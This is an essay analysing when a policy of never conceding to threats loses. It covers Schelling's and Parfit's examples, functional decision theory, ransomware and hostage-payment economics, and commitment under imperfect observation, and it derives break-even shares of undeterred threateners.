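# When Refusing Every Threat Loses: Undeterred and Precommitted Threateners

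## How refusing threats is supposed to work

A threat is a demand backed by the prospect of harm if the other party refuses. Kidnappers and blackmailers make threats, and so do unions, creditors and governments. Anyone who might receive one can adopt the old rule of never giving in. The reasoning is that most extortionists make threats for gain, so they won't threaten someone who never gives in. But some threats arrive anyway, and a person who follows the rule then suffers the full harm. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends on how often that happens and on who makes the threats.

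The threatener is the party that makes a demand, and the target is the party that faces it. A target practices rigid refusal if it never concedes to a threat, regardless of who makes the threat or what is at stake.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes extortion feasible, gives a simple example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Bob's concession cost, *c*, is $1,000, and the harm he faces, *d*, is $10,000. Alice's gain from a concession, *g*, is $1,000, and her execution cost, *k*, is $500.

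The order of moves matters. Bob already has a policy about threats when Alice decides whether to threaten him. If she threatens him, Bob pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice presses the button or backs down.

| What happens | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Alice makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| Alice threatens, Bob pays | +$1,000 | −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice presses | −$500 | −$10,000 |
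| Alice threatens, Bob refuses, Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |

Game theorists solve such a game from the last move backwards. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing, so she backs down if she is free to choose. If Bob foresees this, he can ignore her threat. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that the distinctive feature of such threats is that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, before or after the refusal. She therefore has to find a way to commit herself, such as staking her reputation on it, signing a contract with a third party, or giving the button to an agent whose pay depends on pressing it.

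If Alice can do this, and does it when she makes the threat, Bob must choose between losing $1,000 by paying and losing $10,000 by refusing. If he looks only at those two numbers, he pays. Alice foresees that he will pay, so she threatens him.

If Bob has a policy of refusing threats and Alice knows it, she stays silent, because a threat would lose her $500 (the third row of the table) and silence leaves her at zero. Alice is a responsive threatener here, meaning one who threatens only if she expects to gain from the target's reply. Bob loses nothing by having this policy against responsive threateners, because he never has to act on it. He would be just as safe if the button could destroy ten million dollars. The size of the harm matters again once anyone threatens him despite the policy.

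This depends on Alice knowing Bob's policy, believing it, caring how he replies, and not having committed herself before looking at it. Any of these conditions can fail. She may have picked Bob's name off a list without learning his policy. She may have heard about the policy and reasonably taken it for a bluff, since, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out, everyone has an interest in seeming to be a refuser, whatever they would really do. She may hate Bob enough to gladly pay $500 to ruin him. Or she may have arranged last week for the button to go off at any refusal, with no way to cancel it.

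That last possibility is a problem even in theory. If two agents can read each other's source code, the threatener might see that the target will refuse and drop the threat. According to the essay, it seems just as plausible at first glance that the threatener verifiably commits first and the target, seeing this, gives in. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does. Decision theorists call this contest a commitment race.

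An undeterred threatener is someone who, for any of these reasons, threatens even a target that will refuse. When Bob meets one, his policy of refusing costs him $10,000, when paying might have cost him $1,000. Whether he should have the policy therefore depends on the mix of responsive and undeterred threateners. The break-even share is the proportion at which refusing and conceding cost the same.

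### Threats and acts in the threatener's own interest

A bank writes to a borrower that he must pay his mortgage or lose the house. The letter has the same form as Alice's message, but a borrower who treats it as a threat and ignores it will soon lose the house. The bank can recover its money by selling the house, so in the terms of the basic game, its execution cost is below zero. A reputation for refusing threats gives the bank no reason to hold off, because it gains from foreclosing even if the borrower never gives in.

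Schelling proposed the word "warning" for cases in which the speaker would want to carry out the announced harm anyway. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he would want to call them anyway if the man stayed. If he says instead that he will shoot, he is making a threat. Rigid refusal is a policy about threats in this narrower sense, in which the threatener announces a harm that it would not otherwise choose.

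The line is harder to draw than the mortgage example suggests. *Factors of extortion scenarios* draws it by comparison with a default, roughly what the threatener would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends, and acknowledges that this notion is vague. By this standard, a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency counts as extortion if a pure egoist would by default walk past, yet most people are better off with the law.

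Reputation complicates the distinction further. A moneylender may smash a debtor's windows at a loss because his other debtors are watching. He then has a reason to carry out the harm, but only because threats work on people. A useful test is whether the harm would still be worth inflicting if neither the target nor any onlooker would ever change their behavior because of it. The bank would still repossess, but the moneylender would have no reason to smash the windows. Much criminal punishment would also not be worth inflicting under this test, and Schelling counted society's threats to prosecute as threats proper, so calling something a threat does not imply that the person making it is in the wrong.

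### The best policy and the worst act

Before any threat, Bob compares two policies. If his policy is to pay, Alice will threaten him to get $1,000. If his policy is to refuse, an Alice who responds to his policy won't threaten him, so refusing is better. But suppose he does receive a threat, from an Alice who has committed herself to carrying it out. Bob now compares two acts, and the refusal that the better policy requires would leave him $9,000 worse off than paying.

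Bob's concern for his reputation narrows this gap, because paying may invite further demands and so cost him more than $1,000 in total. But refusing today would break even only if he expected it to prevent nine more such demands.

Alice can make the same calculation. If Bob will be free to reconsider when the time comes, she can expect him to pay, so his earlier announcement won't deter her. Binding is meant to solve this problem. It is any step that penalizes a later concession by the target or makes one impossible. Schelling collected examples. A person could in principle evade extortion by drugging himself, getting his assets legally impounded, or breaking the hand he signs checks with. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Schelling also suggested, as "perhaps impractical", a law that would lock up the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped,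 so that nobody could pay the kidnapper.

In each case the target gives up an option that it would badly want once threatened, and is safer because everyone can see that the option is gone. The target must show its obstinacy before the threatener commits herself. Afterwards, Schelling wrote, "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town". If both sides have bound themselves, both would like to undo Alice's commitment before she presses the button, but they may be unable to.

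Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) turned Schelling's remark about drugs into a story. A robber demands the gold in a man's safe and says he will start shooting the man's children one by one unless he has it within five minutes. If the father hands over the gold, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them from describing the getaway car. If the father refuses, the robber may shoot one child to show that he means it. The father takes a drug that makes him briefly but thoroughly irrational. He tells the robber that he loves his children and begs him to kill them. When the robber tortures him, he cries out and asks for more. Threats and torture can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only run. The robber also has less reason to kill him, because he is in no state to note down a number plate.

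Parfit held that on any plausible theory it was rational to take the drug, but that what the father does under its influence is still irrational. He called this "rational irrationality". The drug works even after the robber has made his threat because he came for gold and is still free to leave without it. If he had bound himself to start shooting at the fifth minute, the drug would have taken away the father's last chance of buying him off.

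Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, later gave a version in which ignoring threats ends badly. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One tries to enslave the other by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. The other makes himself a "threat-ignorer", with every reason to expect that this will keep him free. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he is given a coconut. If the threat-ignorer stays true to his disposition, both of them die.

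Parfit was arguing with the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is beneficial to have. Gauthier at first accepted that ignoring the bomber would be rational. He later allowed people to abandon a disposition once it had plainly failed to make their lives go better. Parfit replied with a revised story in which being a threat-ignorer had saved the man's life some time ago, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so he could go free by giving up one coconut. Because the man's disposition has on balance done him good, it would still be rational under Gauthier's revised rule for him to ignore the threat and die. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

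This is hard to dispute in the case of the coconut, but it helps the islander less before any threat is made. If he is transparent and would give in as soon as refusing became fatal, he is not a threat-ignorer, and the bomber will see this and keep threatening him. To be protected at all, he has to accept that he will refuse even when refusing is fatal, and hope that the bomber rarely lapses and threatens him anyway.

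### Decision theories that choose policies

Under causal decision theory, one of the two standard accounts of rational choice, an agent considers only what its act will cause. Once a threat has been made, the target cannot undo it, so the target gives in. Some decision theorists think this is the wrong way to choose. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets out a theory of the same name, which starts from the observation that a threatener who predicts the target has in effect already worked through the target's reasoning. The agent therefore asks which output of its own decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, including the effects that come through other people's predictions of it. Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent chooses a policy, a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe, before taking any observation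 into account, and then follows that policy whatever it observes.

People who defend refusing threats recommend ignoring them because they think the choice of reply also determines whether the threat is made. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) contrast two ways of thinking about a blackmailer who has already released a computer virus. A causal reasoner treats the virus's release as fixed and pays. Someone who asks what an agent in that position ought to do may notice that the answer determines whether the blackmailer targets such agents at all.

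Yudkowsky and Soares give a similar case with numbers. A blackmailer has a secret that incriminates both her and the target. She has written a program that will publish the secret, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop the program once it is running, and she runs it only if she predicts that the target will pay. Causal reasoners pay, which makes them worth blackmailing, and they would willingly pay beforehand for a device that bound them to refuse. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses without the device because it acts as it would have bound itself to act, so a blackmailer who predicts it correctly does not blackmail it.

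The protection is only as good as the prediction. A stranger can check that a court has frozen someone's bank account, whereas a decision procedure deters only those who can read it. Yudkowsky and Soares do let their blackmailer make mistakes. If there is a 0.09 percent chance that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay, refusing costs $900 on average. Paying costs $1,000 every time, so the agent refuses, and it does so even with the letter in its hand, knowing that she has misjudged it and that the million is lost. At an error rate of 0.11 percent the average loss from refusing is $1,100, and the agent pays. (The paper prints 0.011 percent, which would make the loss $110 and is evidently a slip.)

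Functional decision theory does not always recommend refusing threats, despite its reputation for never giving in. Its advice depends on how often refusers are threatened anyway. If giving in costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, mistakenly threatening one refuser in a thousand is enough to reverse the advice.

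## The share of undeterred threateners at which refusal starts to lose

People who argue about paying ransoms tend to leave out the share of threateners who are undeterred. openDemocracy's *In the name of deterrence* lays out two common arguments. The first is that if a government would spend £50,000 on a dangerous stretch of road to prevent one expected death, it seems that it should pay the same sum to free a hostage. This argument considers only a hostage who has already been taken and ignores how the policy affects later hostage-taking. The usual reply is that a rule of never paying will deter anyone from taking hostages, which assumes that every hostage-taker responds to the policy. Most targets probably face some threateners who respond to the policy and some who don't, and simple arithmetic covers the whole range.

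Suppose that *N* people would threaten a target that always concedes. The undeterred share, *u*, is the fraction of them who would also threaten a target that practices rigid refusal. The target that always concedes faces *N* threats and loses *c* each time, or *N·c* in total. The target that always refuses faces only *N·u* threats, but each one costs it the full harm *d*, or *N·u·d* in total. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

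*u* < *c*/*d*

and *c*/*d* is the break-even share. *N* has dropped out. It affects how much is at stake, but not which policy is better.

Imagine a target who faces 100 potential threateners, loses 10 by conceding to a threat, and loses 100 if a threat is carried out. Conceding to all of them loses 1,000. If 5 percent are undeterred, refusing loses 500 and is the better policy. If 20 percent are undeterred, refusing loses 2,000, twice as much as conceding. The two policies lose the same amount at 10 percent, which is the loss from one concession divided by the harm from one threat. The same calculation gave Bob's break-even share of 10 percent and the 0.1 percent in the blackmail case of Yudkowsky and Soares.

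These figures only illustrate how the quantities are related. Nobody has published a measurement of *u* that a target could look up, and it is hard to see how anyone could measure it directly, since *N* includes threats that nobody made. Even much simpler quantities are uncertain. *To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) applies models of kidnapping to ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can sell back the key. For CryptoLocker, one of the first technically sound examples, the paper reports that estimates of the share of victims who paid range from 2 percent to 40 percent.

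### Empty threats and useless payments

In the basic formula, every undeterred threatener carries out its threat after a refusal, but some will be bluffing, and others will lose interest or get caught. If undeterred threateners carry out only a fraction *e* of refused threats, the average loss per refusal is *e·d*, and the break-even share rises to *c*/(*e·d*). In the example, an *e* of 0.5 raises the break-even share from 10 percent to 20 percent.

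The formula also has every concession buying complete safety. A kidnapper may take the money and kill the hostage anyway. A ransomware victim who pays has, as *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) points out, no guarantee of fully recovering the data. If the harm still follows a concession with probability *r*, each concession costs *c* + *r·d*, and the break-even share becomes

(*c* + *r·d*)/(*e·d*).

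With *r* at 0.05, conceding loses 15 on average and refusing loses 50, so the two modest corrections have raised the threshold from 10 percent to 30 percent.

If *r* is high enough, the threshold exceeds 100 percent, and the target should refuse even if its policy deters nobody. In the example, this happens when *r* exceeds 0.4. Some figures suggest that ransomware victims may be in this position. The British Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025) cites industry research from 2023 in which an attack cost organizations that paid an average of $5.06 million, compared with $5.17 million for those that did not. The first figure excludes the ransom, so paying was more expensive overall when the ransom exceeded about $110,000. In the previous year's research, the difference was $630,000. But these averages cover organizations that chose whether to pay. If those with the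 worst damage were the most likely to pay, paying reduced costs by more than the averages suggest.

We also have a reason to expect *r* to be low when the threatener extorts people for a living. Cartwright and colleagues model a criminal who can keep the ransom without returning the files. If returning them takes any effort and keeping them adds little punishment, the criminal won't return them. Victims foresee this and don't pay, so the business fails. A criminal with many victims therefore has an interest in a perfect record of returning files, while a one-time kidnapper has less to lose by cheating. Some ransomware criminals do seem to cultivate such a record. The group behind CryptoWall had a good reputation for returning files, and the University of Calgary got its files back after paying $20,000.

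So far *c* and *d* have been fixed numbers, but the threatener chooses how much to demand. Cartwright and colleagues adapt a kidnapping game by the economist Reinhard Selten in which the victim can answer a demand with a lower offer. The lower the offer, the more likely the criminal is to destroy the files in anger, up to a probability *a* if the victim offers nothing. If *a* were zero, the criminal would accept any positive offer, so nobody would take a high demand seriously. With no risk of arrest, the most profitable demand is *a*/(1 + *a*) of what the files are worth to the victim. When *a* is 0.5, this is a third of their value. A victim who refuses loses half the value on average, so the break-even share is two-thirds. In general, the share is 1/(1 + *a*), which is never below one half.

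This is a surprisingly good result for refusers, because a threatener who knows how much the target would pay, and sets the demand accordingly, leaves the target with little to save by paying. But the criminal has to know what the files are worth, which Cartwright and colleagues think is unlikely in ransomware. A criminal who sets one price for the average victim will sometimes demand a hundredth of what the files are worth to their owner. With *a* still at 0.5, that owner's break-even share is 2 percent.

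The target can also influence the ratio somewhat. A firm with a recent backup loses little when a criminal destroys its files. If backups cut the harm in the original example from 100 to 20, the break-even share rises from 10 percent to 50 percent. If they cut it below 10, refusing loses less than giving in, whoever makes the threat.

### Costs that fall on other people

Since giving in encourages further threats, as *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes, it is tempting to set *c* higher than the sum demanded. But *N* already includes everyone who would threaten a target known to concede, so a target that adds their future demands to *c* counts them twice. (It makes sense to add them when the choice is about a single threat and the target's policy is still open.)

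*N* leaves out threats against other people. *"Extortionality" in Ransomware Attacks* models several firms over several periods, and in each period a breached firm decides whether to pay. Payments encourage attackers, which raises every firm's chance of a later breach. Suppose that in the running example each payment of 10 also causes losses of 10 to other firms. The firm's own break-even share is still 10 percent, but for the firms as a group it is 20 percent. If 15 percent of threateners are undeterred, the firm does better by paying, even though its refusal would be better for the group.

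A gap of this kind is the usual argument for taking the decision away from the victim. In January 2025 the Home Office proposed banning ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, hoping criminals would learn that "the UK does not pay". It also considered a ban for everyone, but found little support in industry, where the consensus was that victims should be able to pay as a last resort. This is roughly what one would expect from firms that bear the harm of refusing themselves and share the benefit with everyone else. A general ban would be right only if the undeterred share were below the higher, collective threshold, and the Home Office acknowledges that underreporting limits its evidence about ransomware of any kind.

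### Rare and very large harms

The break-even share shrinks as the harm grows relative to the demand. Suppose a target faces 1,000 potential threateners, each of whom demands 1 and threatens a harm of 1,000. If the target concedes to all of them, it loses 1,000. If it refuses, it loses the same amount when one threatener is undeterred and 2,000 when two are, so refusal can be the worse policy even if it deters 998 of the 1,000.

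Refusal can start to lose at a much lower share of undeterred threateners when harms vary a lot in size, because *d* is then an average, and a few extreme cases can make up most of it. In the example of 100 threateners who each demand 10, if 99 of every 100 carried-out threats still do harm of 100 but the other does harm of 100,000, the average harm rises to about 1,100. The break-even share then falls from 10 percent to about 0.9 percent. If 5 percent of the threateners are undeterred, the target loses about 5,500 on average by refusing, compared with 1,000 by conceding.

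The refuser would probably not notice, because it can expect only five threats and there is a 95 percent chance that none of them is extreme. In that case it loses 500, half of what it would have lost by conceding, and the policy looks like a success to everyone watching. When the worst harms are rare and enormous, a good record over a modest number of threats is therefore weak evidence for refusing.

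British figures give some idea of how widely losses might vary. Redcar and Cleveland council put its losses from a 2020 ransomware attack at about £8.7 million, and the outsourcing company Capita expected costs of £15 million to £20 million from a 2023 attack. The Home Office cites these alongside a scenario from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, in which a cyberattack on electricity distribution in the South East causes direct production losses of £7.2 billion to £53.6 billion, with a central estimate of £18.1 billion. The central estimate is about 900 times the top of Capita's range. The scenario is not specific to ransomware, and the comparison doesn't indicate how often such an attack would happen. But if one refusal in a thousand led to a loss of that size and the rest led to losses like Capita's, that one refusal would account for about half of the total.

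A larger harm leaves the threshold unchanged if the demand grows in proportion, because the ratio between them stays the same. Somebody who could switch off a region's electricity would presumably ask for more than somebody who had locked a council's files. But in the kidnapping game, the criminal gains nothing by demanding more than the victim can pay, so the target's means limit *c* but not *d*.

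The formula should average only over the threats that undeterred threateners make. If the people who threaten the worst harms are also the hardest to deter, an average over all threats will be too low, and refusing will look safer than it is.

### Conceding only to the undeterred

A target could also refuse every responsive threatener and concede to every undeterred one. If the responsive threateners knew this, they would stay away, and the target would lose only *N·u·c*. In the running example, this is 50 when 5 percent of threateners are undeterred and 200 when 20 percent are. As long as there are some threateners of each kind and *c* is less than *d*, the target loses less this way than by always conceding or always refusing.

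A target that pays only the threateners whom refusal won't stop has to tell them apart from the responsive ones, who will try to look undeterred so that they get paid too. In Selten's game, the criminal's income depends on how likely the victim thinks he is to destroy the files out of anger, with nothing to gain, so a criminal who seems more dangerous can charge more.

Suppose a fifth of the responsive threateners can pass for undeterred, and the target mistakes a fifth of the undeterred threateners for bluffers and refuses them. With 5 percent undeterred, 19 imitators collect 10 each, four undeterred threateners collect 10 each, and one carries out its threat. The target loses 330 in total, which is still less than it would lose by refusing everyone. The last row of the table shows the same target's losses when all the responsive threateners can pass for undeterred.

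| Policy | Total cost, 5% undeterred | Total cost, 20% undeterred |
|---|---|---|
| Always concede | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Always refuse | 500 | 2,000 |
| Concede only to the undeterred, without mistakes | 50 | 200 |
| The same, with a fifth of each kind misjudged | 330 | 720 |
| The same, once every responsive threatener can pass for undeterred | 1,090 | 1,360 |

A rough ability to tell undeterred threateners from the rest helps the target a good deal, but only while it is hard to fool. Once every other threatener can pass as undeterred, the target concedes to all the imitators and still suffers harm from the undeterred threateners it misjudged, which is worse than conceding to everyone.

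Some undeterred threateners will attack whatever the target concedes. Zartman (2003), in *Negotiating with Terrorists*, separates "absolute" terrorists from "contingent" ones. Contingent terrorists use other people's lives to bargain for something else. For an absolute terrorist, such as a suicide bomber, the act is complete in itself, so there is nothing to negotiate about and in general no way to dissuade the person. If such a person does make a demand, a target that concedes loses both the concession and whatever the attack destroys. The attack happens under either policy, so its harm should not count against refusing. A target that includes such people in *u* without also raising *r* will overestimate the benefit of giving in.

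### A model in which refusing to negotiate never pays

*Terrorism and game theory* (2003), a review of the field, describes refusing to negotiate with hostage-takers or give in to them as a pillar of American counterterrorism policy. In *To Negotiate or Not to Negotiate, That is the Question*, Steinberg (2015) compares a strict policy like this with a more ambiguous one that leaves negotiation as one of several options. Steinberg models a sequential game between a government and a group that wants political change and may turn to terrorism, and concludes that the strict policy never leaves the government better off.

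That is a much stronger result than the break-even formula gives, and it seems to come mostly from the set-up. A government with the ambiguous policy can do anything a strict one can, including refusing to talk, and it has one more option. An extra option can hurt only if it makes the other side behave worse, which here would mean groups making threats because they hope for negotiations. For "never" to hold, this effect has to be missing from the game or always too small to matter.

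Steinberg's starting point makes that plausible, because the group has its political aim before the game begins, and the game leaves out other groups that might form if they saw it succeed. A kidnapper who wants money can look for another victim when one government won't pay, but a movement that wants change in its own country can get it only there, so a refusal leaves its motive intact. In the formula, this is close to setting *u* at 1. Refusing then loses whenever the harm exceeds the concession cost, as it does in every case where anyone would consider conceding.

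Losses also mount faster for the government in Steinberg's game than for the group, so trying to wait the group out hurts the government more. Democratic governments in particular want to end the game early. Nondemocratic ones may be better able to wait, but even they gain nothing from the strict rule, since a government that can wait can do so without forbidding itself to talk. Democracies also become more likely to strike first when they can't negotiate, so a ban on talking may lead them into a fight.

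Steinberg's strict policy forbids negotiation, whereas rigid refusal forbids only concessions. A government that never concedes can still talk to hostage-takers to play for time or find out who they are. Part of the strict policy's loss may come from giving up such talks, which a rigid refuser can still hold.

A government should refuse even a group that no policy could have deterred if conceding would lead to enough later violence. *Conciliation, Counterterrorism, and Patterns of Terrorist Violence* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2005) starts from reports that terrorism often increases after governments make concessions, and proposes a model in which terrorist organizations become more militant afterward. If a government gives up something worth 10 and the violence that follows does another 120 in harm, it loses 130 by conceding, which is worse than suffering a threatened harm of 100.

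Steinberg's result is therefore most useful to a government that faces an established movement with a political grievance and has some chance of settling it. It is a poor guide to kidnapping for ransom, where the kidnappers may well choose their victims based on who pays.

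## Threateners who do not know or do not believe the policy

Kidnappers who choose victims based on who pays must first find out who pays, and some will get it wrong. A kidnapper may not know his hostage's nationality, let alone what her government has said about ransoms. A ransomware gang that attacks a thousand firms won't research each one. Other criminals will know the policy but think it is a bluff. All of these are responsive threateners, but they threaten a refuser anyway.

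Let *q* be the fraction of responsive threateners who know the policy and believe it. A refuser then receives threats from the undeterred share, *u*, and also from the responsive threateners who are unaware or unconvinced, (1 − *u*)(1 − *q*). The two add up to an effective undeterred share of

1 − *q*(1 − *u*).

In the running example (100 potential threateners, *c* = 10, *d* = 100), refusing is clearly better than conceding when 5 percent are undeterred. But if only 90 percent of the responsive threateners know and believe the policy, the effective undeterred share rises to 14.5 percent, above the break-even share of 10 percent. Refusing then loses 1,450 and conceding loses 1,000. About two-thirds of the loss from refusing comes from people the policy would have stopped if they had known about it and believed it. Refusing is better only if *q*, the share of responsive threateners who know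 and believe the policy, exceeds roughly 95 percent.

This is too pessimistic if mistaken threateners tend to back down after the target refuses. If half of them do, refusing loses 975, slightly less than conceding. So the better choice depends largely on whether the threateners committed themselves before discovering their mistake.

A threatener may ignore the policy even if she partly believes it. Suppose she is committed to carrying out her threat if the target refuses, which she thinks will happen with probability *p*. If she gains *g* when the target gives in and loses *k* when she has to carry out the threat, the threat is worth making when (1 − *p*)*g* is greater than *p·k*, which means when *p* is below *g*/(*g* + *k*). Alice stood to gain $1,000, and pressing her button would have cost her $500, so her cutoff is two-thirds. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Bob will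 refuse, she still expects to make $100 by threatening him. If pressing the button cost only $10, she would threaten him unless she was about 99 percent sure he would refuse. A reputation for refusing is therefore unlikely to deter threats that cost little to carry out.

### When observers can misread a commitment

A refuser may have to do more than publicize its policy well enough to bring *q* close to 1. The usual models of commitment assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the order of moves but relaxed the assumption of perfect observation, and found a problem that remains even when everyone receives almost perfect information.

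Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, works through Bagwell's example with these payoffs, the leader's first:

| | Follower plays S | Follower plays C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays S | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| Leader plays C | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

The leader does better with C whatever the follower does, and the follower wants to match the leader. If they move at the same time, both play C and the leader gets 4. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader plays S, the follower matches it, and the leader gets 5, so commitment is worth one point to the leader.

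Now suppose that the follower gets a report of the leader's move that is wrong 1 percent of the time. Could both players be certain that the leader will play S? A follower who was certain of this would treat a report of C as a mistake and play S anyway. But then the leader could switch to C, which the follower would disregard, and collect 6. The certainty defeats itself. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomizes is the one where both play C, so the slightest noise destroys the whole advantage of moving first. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own.)

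Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on ruling out randomization. Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players randomize, and its outcome is close to that of full commitment when the noise is small. With 1 percent noise, the leader plays S 99 percent of the time. Because the leader occasionally plays C, a report of C is as likely to be true as false. The follower acts on such a report about half the time, which is enough to keep the leader from playing C more often. The leader earns 4.99, almost the 5 it would earn with full commitment. Turocy finds that this equilibrium exists as long as the reports are at least 75 percent accurate.

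The published model closest to refusing threats is about a chain store that wants to keep competitors out of its markets. Fighting a new entrant loses the store money, just as refusing a threat hurts the target, and is worthwhile only if it deters later entrants. In earlier models, a small chance that the store was predisposed to fight was enough to deter nearly all of them. In Adolph and Wolfstetter's *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1996), a store that can commit to a plan chooses which one, and entrants observe that choice with slight error. Competitors then enter every market, and the store never fights. Stores that can't commit also have every reason to announce the same plan as those that can, so entrants can't use an announcement to tell them apart.

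Adolph and Wolfstetter did not allow commitments to a random plan, and acknowledged that such commitments might restore deterrence, as they do in Bagwell's game. They still thought the standard criteria for choosing between equilibria favored theirs, because each player would strictly lose by deviating from it.

*How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) raises a more practical objection. Bagwell's follower ignores the report because she is already certain of the leader's move. People are rarely that certain about anyone. They may doubt the other side's rationality or not know what it wants, so they can learn something even from an imperfect report. The paper cites a model by Giovanni Maggi in which the leader has private information about its own situation. Commitment keeps most of its value there without any randomizing, because different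 kinds of leader act differently and the follower has to use the report to find out which kind she faces. Extortion probably resembles this model more than Bagwell's. Some targets cannot raise the money and others would pay at once, so most criminals have good reason to take evidence about a particular target seriously.

### What people do in the laboratory

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's claim on 142 participants at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game had the same structure as the one above, with payoffs in German marks. Leaders wrote their choice on a sticker and stuck it inside an envelope. They then drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, decided, and only then opened the envelope.

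In one group, the follower always saw the leader's true choice. In the second, the report of that choice was wrong 1 percent of the time, and in the third, 10 percent of the time. Each group had 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds and never met the same opponent twice. Another 22 people played ten rounds with the 10 percent error rate.

| Error rate | Leaders committing in the first round | Leaders committing in the last round |
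|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1 percent | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10 percent, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10 percent, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's prediction looked plausible for beginners facing noticeable noise, but failed once people had some experience. Followers mostly believed the report. In the noisy games, they went against a report of S in only 16 of 212 cases. Leaders learned to expect this, which made committing worthwhile.

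The result may not carry over to more complicated choices. *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition* (Hildenbrand 2010), a survey of such experiments, reports that leaders do almost exactly what the theory of commitment predicts when each player has two options, but that the results were much less favorable to the theory in a noisy version with twenty options each. Noise may not be the reason, since leaders with many options often fail to exploit their position even when followers see everything. Refusing or conceding is a choice between two options, which is somewhat reassuring. But the laboratory players had five or ten chances to learn, which most kidnappers and victims don't get.

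Other experiments show that it matters whether the other side can see the commitment. Poulsen (2007), in *Learning to Make Strategic Moves*, had pairs of players divide 100 points. The first player made a demand, and the second could decide beforehand not to look at it, much as a target might make itself unreachable. If their two demands added up to more than 100, both got nothing. The second players learned not to look when the first player would know about it, and to look when the first player would not. They took considerably longer to learn not to look, which suggests that people are slow to see the benefit of giving up information.

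In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), one player proposed how to split €12, but the other could first commit to rejecting anything below a minimum, which the proposer always saw. In the late rounds, these pairs lost almost none of the money, whereas pairs in which nobody could commit still lost some to rejections. Players who committed asked for only about half, although in theory they could have held out for €10. Hardly any proposers offered less than a minimum that was certain, visible and moderate.

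### Applying the argument to threats

None of these papers models extortion. The following calculation adapts Bagwell's argument to extortion and is not a result from the literature. A target chooses whether to refuse or concede, and each potential threatener gets a report of that choice. Each report is wrong with probability *ε*. Responsive threateners commit themselves when they make a threat, so every refused threat is carried out.

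Start by supposing that everyone is certain the target will refuse. A responsive threatener who hears that it would pay dismisses the report as an error and stays away. Only the undeterred make threats, and for each potential threatener the target loses *u·d* on average. If it secretly adopted a policy of conceding, the same people would threaten it and it would lose only *u·c*. Switching saves

*u*(*d* − *c*).

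With 5 percent undeterred, the target in the running example would lose 50 in total instead of 500 if it secretly dropped its policy of refusing. Anyone who can work this out no longer has grounds for being certain that the target will refuse, so certain refusal cannot be sustained, however small *ε* is. The argument requires some undeterred threateners. If *u* is zero, a refuser never loses anything by its policy and has nothing to gain by secretly dropping it.

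Always conceding is stable. If all threateners are certain that the target concedes, they dismiss any report that it has started refusing, so a target that did start refusing would suffer the full harm from all of them.

A mostly refusing equilibrium can survive as well. In it, the target refuses with a probability close to 1. Responsive threateners stay away if they hear that it refuses, and if they hear that it concedes, they threaten it with probability *β*. For the target to be willing to do either, refusing and conceding must cost it the same:

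*d*[*u* + (1 − *u*)*εβ*] = *c*[*u* + (1 − *u*)(1 − *ε*)*β*]

The left side is the cost of refusing, which includes threats from people who wrongly heard that the target would pay. The right side is the cost of conceding, which includes threats from people who heard correctly. Solving for *β* gives

*β* = *u*(*d* − *c*) / ((1 − *u*)[*c* − *ε*(*c* + *d*)]).

Since *β* is a probability and can't exceed 1, this equilibrium exists only if *ε* is below *c*/(*c* + *d*) and

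*u* ≤ (*c* − *ε*(*c* + *d*)) / (*d* − *ε*(*c* + *d*)).

With no noise, the right side is *c*/*d*, the ordinary break-even share. Noise lowers it quickly:

| Error rate of the reports | Largest undeterred share at which mostly refusing survives |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1% | 9.0% |
| 3% | 6.9% |
| 5% | 4.8% |
| 9.1% or more | none |

With 5 percent of threateners undeterred and a 1 percent error rate in observing the policy, responsive threateners who hear that the target concedes make the threat about 53 percent of the time. If they gain twice as much from a concession as they would lose by carrying out the threat, as Alice does, the target refuses about 99.5 percent of the time. It loses about 551 on average, compared with 500 under perfect observation and 1,000 if it always conceded. A small error rate therefore adds little to the target's loss if the players reach this equilibrium. Above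 an error rate of about 4.8 percent, though, the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the target always concedes.

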